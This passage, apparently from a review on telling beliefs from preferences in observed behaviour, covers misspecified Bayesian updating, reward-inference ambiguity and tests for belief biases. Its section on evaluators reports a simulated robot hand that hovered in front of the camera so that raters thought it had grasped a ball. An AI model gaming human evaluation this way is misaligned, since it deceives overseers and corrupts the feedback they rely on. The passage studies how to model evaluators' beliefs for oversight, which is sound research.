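Bohren and Hauser point out that Pooya Molavi gets a broader result by letting the agent expect observations that never occur. Suppose a clinician thinks that each patient gets up to two doses and that each dose works with probability θ. The probability of recovery is then θ after the first dose and θ(1 − θ) after the second, and the probability of no recovery is (1 − θ)². If recoveries after a second dose never appear in the record, a clinician who updates by Bayes' rule will count every failure twice. But if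 θ is 0.7, the chance of seeing no such recovery in 50 patients is less than 1 in 100,000, so a sensible clinician would eventually give up the model. A misspecified model can reproduce many biases, but it explains an agent's behaviour only if the agent could plausibly keep believing it.

Errors in weighing evidence and priors can also be described as Bayesian updating. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) shows that Grether's rule with equal weights on the evidence and the prior is equivalent to Bayes' rule applied to a distorted prior. In the cab problem, the probability that the cab was green and the witness said green is 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12. The probability that it was blue and the witness said green is 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.17. Replacing both numbers with their square roots and then applying Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that the cab was green, the same result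 as giving the evidence and the prior half their proper weight.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some non-Bayesian rules can do better than Bayes' rule when the model is wrong. For example, a clinician who uses Bayes' rule but wrongly assumes a fixed success rate will barely react if the rate changes after 800 patients, while one who uses a delta rule will notice the change quickly.

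### Trading beliefs against preferences

A preference can also lead to the same actions as a biased belief. Suppose the clinician can treat a patient or leave them alone. A recovery is worth 3 units, and a failed treatment is worth −2 because of side effects. A clinician who knows the true success rate *p* should treat when 3*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.4.

In the long run, the clinician who counts failures twice believes that the odds of success are half what they really are. This clinician treats only when

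p/(2(1 − p)) > 2/3

which means when *p* is above 0.571. A clinician with correct beliefs who thinks a failure costs 4 units instead of 2 has exactly the same threshold. Changing the gain from a recovery or the cost of a failure doesn't help to separate them, because halving the odds always has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the cost.

If choices are noisy, the two clinicians behave slightly differently. When *p* is 0.5, treatment has an expected value of −0.33 for the clinician with the biased belief and −0.5 for the one with the stronger dislike of failure. Under the softmax rule, the first would treat against their own judgement a little more often. An observer could use this difference only if they knew how noisy each clinician's choices were.

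### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

The problem is much more general than this example. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's false beliefs and biases. Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

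To separate the two parts, an observer might look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing and follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation.
- The agent is perfectly rational, and all it wants is to do exactly what it does.
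- The agent wants to avoid doing what it does, and always picks the action it likes least.

A program for any correct explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it needs only a few more lines to produce one of these three explanations. A sensible account of a person would probably need a longer program, because it would have to specify the size of each bias in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments.

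Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. A clinician who wants patients to recover and usually chooses well would act the same way as one who wants them to stay ill and usually chooses badly. The second description is almost as simple as the first, since it adds only two minus signs. More data can't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

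In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, even though they involve opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win.

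Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents want or how they reason, which no amount of behaviour could establish. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The inverse online learning model also relies on one, perceived optimality, which rules out a clinician who wants patients to do badly. Inference from behaviour is therefore still possible despite the theorem, but its conclusions depend on assumptions that need support from elsewhere.

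### Learning biases instead of assuming them

This ambiguity matters most to an observer who wants to help the agent reach its goals, because acting on a mistaken view of those goals could make things worse. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a few added assumptions could help such an observer. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because an agent that consistently pursues the opposite of its goals would also satisfy the assumption. So they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks.

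Simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptations, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as planned. Each type also had a version with noisy choices. A neural network learned from 8,000 examples how the agents planned, and Shah and colleagues used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

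| What the observer assumed | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is optimal apart from noise | 79.7% |
| The agent's goals are known in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to optimal, and the network learns the rest | 86.4% |
| No starting assumption of near-optimality | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without a starting point near optimality, the network learned to predict actions, but the inferred rewards were almost useless.

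Most of the advantage over assuming optimality came from handling noise. Averaged over the six types of agent without noise, assuming optimality did about as well as learning, at about 87% each. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy agents prone to temptation. For these, knowing the goals in most tasks raised the result from about 76% to about 99%. It did not help with the overconfident agents, whose false beliefs about their moves make them the closest to the biased learners discussed here.

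Neural networks also recovered less of the reward for an optimal agent, about 87% compared with 98.1% for an exact planning formula. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of flexibility, and they recommend combining learning with what researchers already know about human biases. But an exact formula is only useful if it fits the agent, and the same formula recovered 8.7% when the agent was optimal apart from noise.

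### What a wrong model of a person costs

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) avoided the losses from neural networks by calculating every inference exactly in small simulated worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They created biased agents by changing one part of the formula that a rational agent uses to plan. For example, an optimistic agent exaggerated the probability of good results, and a short-sighted one ignored distant rewards. The observer started with a prior over the reward functions and updated it after watching the agent.

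An observer that treated a biased agent as rational apart from noise could end up with worse beliefs about the reward than it had before watching. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed only noise. When the agent was short-sighted, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

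An observer can learn even more from a biased agent than from a rational one if it models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four possible goals, which differed in the weight placed on speed. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever its goal, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who looked only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, and watching it cut the effective number of possible goals from four to two. In the small worlds, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses was more informative than rationality at some strength.

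These agents had fixed biases and did not learn from experience, so the results don't directly show what happens when an observer assumes the wrong update rule. They do suggest that assuming a roughly correct recency or negativity bias would be better than assuming exact updating with noisy choices, although none of these studies tested this.

### What evaluators think they saw

Companies that train AI systems often ask people to rate what a system has done, and these ratings also depend on the raters' beliefs. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera. Evaluators who watched the video thought the hand had succeeded, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what evaluators believe they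 have seen. A designer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could treat their approval as evidence that they valued grasping.

In Lang and Forré's model, a person describes behaviour by a list of features and gives each a value *R*. The rating is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly the person believes each feature is present. If ε(o) is the list of believed strengths after observation *o*, then

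rating(o) = ε(o) · R

An observer who knows ε can use the ratings to work out *R*, and then apply *R* to what really happened. Suppose the features are grasping the ball and handling it gently. If the evaluator believes that both are present in every successful video and gives a rating of 3, the observer can't tell whether grasping is worth 3, 2 or nothing. If the evaluator sees a rough grasp in another video and gives a rating of 2, the observer can infer that grasping is worth 2 and gentleness 1. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The ambiguity is also harmless if the features never occur separately in reality.

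Lang and Forré's results are theoretical and assume that the observer knows the evaluator's beliefs and features. They show that the observer can relax this requirement by using a richer model that can represent every set of values and ratings the true model could. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but did not test this. The proposal therefore still needs a source of information about what evaluators believe.

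### Changing the payoffs and asking for beliefs

An observer who can run experiments can separate beliefs from preferences in several ways, such as changing the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. In the section on fixed update rules, a clinician estimated the new treatment's success rate at 0.431, but an observer wrongly concluded that the clinician believed it was 0.625 and disliked the treatment by an amount worth 0.194. If the next patients had a more serious illness, so that a recovery mattered three times as much, the clinician the observer imagined would value the new treatment at 3 × 0.625 − 0.194 = 1.681 and the old one at 3 × 0.55 = 1.65, and would switch to the new one. The real clinician would still refuse it, because 0.431 is below 0.55 however much a recovery matters.

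Raising the stakes doesn't rule out a preference that grows with them, such as treating each failure as twice as bad. To test for such a preference, the observer can offer a small side bet on whether a patient will recover. If the true success rate is 60%, a clinician who counts each failure twice believes it is 43% and will bet on failure at even odds. A clinician with accurate beliefs who hates failures will still bet on recovery, because the bet doesn't affect the patient. The lottery-ticket method from the section on memory is a more precise version of this test. The observer must be able to set the payoffs, and the clinician must not use the bet as insurance against a bad result.

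It is easier to ask the clinician how likely the treatment is to work. An answer of 0.43 would count against the explanation that the clinician puts the probability at 0.625 but dislikes the treatment. This works only if the clinician answers honestly and acts on the belief they report. People don't always do that. Barron and Yechiam found ordinary recency in people's choices but the reverse in their stated estimates. Asking what share of future patients will recover can also distinguish a misspecified Bayesian from someone who overreacts, as in the earlier example, where the answers were 69% and 55%.

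### Changing the order and the rate of change

Reordering the evidence, the test for recency described earlier, can rule out both a stable preference and Bayesian updating with a fixed success rate as the whole explanation. Showing everyone the same cases in a set order also prevents the hot-stove effect and gives any habit of repeating choices little chance to affect the results. But a Bayesian who expects the success rate to change, a person for whom remembering takes effort, and a person who follows a simple delta rule all still react to the order.

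To test whether the clinician believes in drift, the experimenter can vary how fast the world changes. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule and has learned the true rate of drift should have a learning rate of about 0.1 when the ratio of the variances is 0.011, and about 0.5 when it is 0.5. If the learning rate stays at 0.3 in both settings after long experience, a belief in drift can explain it only if the person never learns the true rate. The experimenter must control the environment and give people time to learn about it.

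The first few outcomes also help distinguish a Bayesian from a simple delta rule. With the ratio at 0.129, a Bayesian who starts with no idea of the treatment's effect moves their estimate all the way to the first outcome, 53% of the way to the second, 40% of the way to the third, and 31% of the way to the sixth. The delta rule moves it 30% of the way every time. The two also differ after a pause. If the effect drifts for ten steps before the next outcome, the Bayesian should move 61% of the way towards it, because the old estimate is out of date. But someone who merely forgets over time could also react more strongly after a pause.

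### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The tests so far require the observer to know or control the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that needs only a person's stated beliefs over time. This is the comparison of squared changes in belief with the fall in uncertainty that Augenblick and colleagues later applied to market prices. When a belief moves from π to π′, the difference between the two is

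movement − fall in uncertainty = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

A Bayesian with a correct model can't expect their next belief to be higher or lower than their present one, so this difference must average zero. A positive average means beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%.

Suppose a treatment is equally likely to be good or bad, and two test results arrive, each correct 75% of the time. The correct probability that the treatment is good starts at 50%, moves to 75% or 25% after the first result, and then to 90%, 50% or 10% after the second. The table compares a Bayesian with three biased agents, using averages over all possible results.

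| Agent | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Counts each result twice | 0.225 | 0.149 |
| Gives each result half its weight | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| Gives the old belief half its weight at each update | 0.123 | 0.078 |

The last agent has a recency bias, because the first result counts for less than the second. Its beliefs move too much for how little it learns, like those of the agent who counts results twice, so the size of the movement alone doesn't show which bias an agent has. All the differences in the table come from the second result, because when the belief starts at exactly 50%, the factor 2π − 1 is zero and no error can show up.

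Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 political events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others, which suggests a stable trait. Careless reporting can also create extra movement, but it would have to be extreme to explain the result. A person whose real belief was 50% would have to report anything from about 25% to 75%.

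The test rules out only Bayesians whose model matches the world. The agent who counts each result twice updates exactly like a Bayesian who thinks the results are 90% accurate. The test measures the mismatch between that agent's beliefs and the evidence, but can't distinguish wrong arithmetic from a wrong model. The test also requires the beliefs to be about one fixed event, such as whether a trial will succeed. If the clinician thinks the success rate is changing, their beliefs about today's rate and next month's are about different things.

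The test also needs beliefs on a known scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if an observer sees only someone's changing estimates of a quantity with no limits on its value, any series of estimates, however volatile, could be typical of some Bayesian. Inverse online learning infers perceived treatment effects from choices, but these effects have no fixed units, so an observer can't apply the test to them without first asking the clinicians for probabilities or offering them bets.
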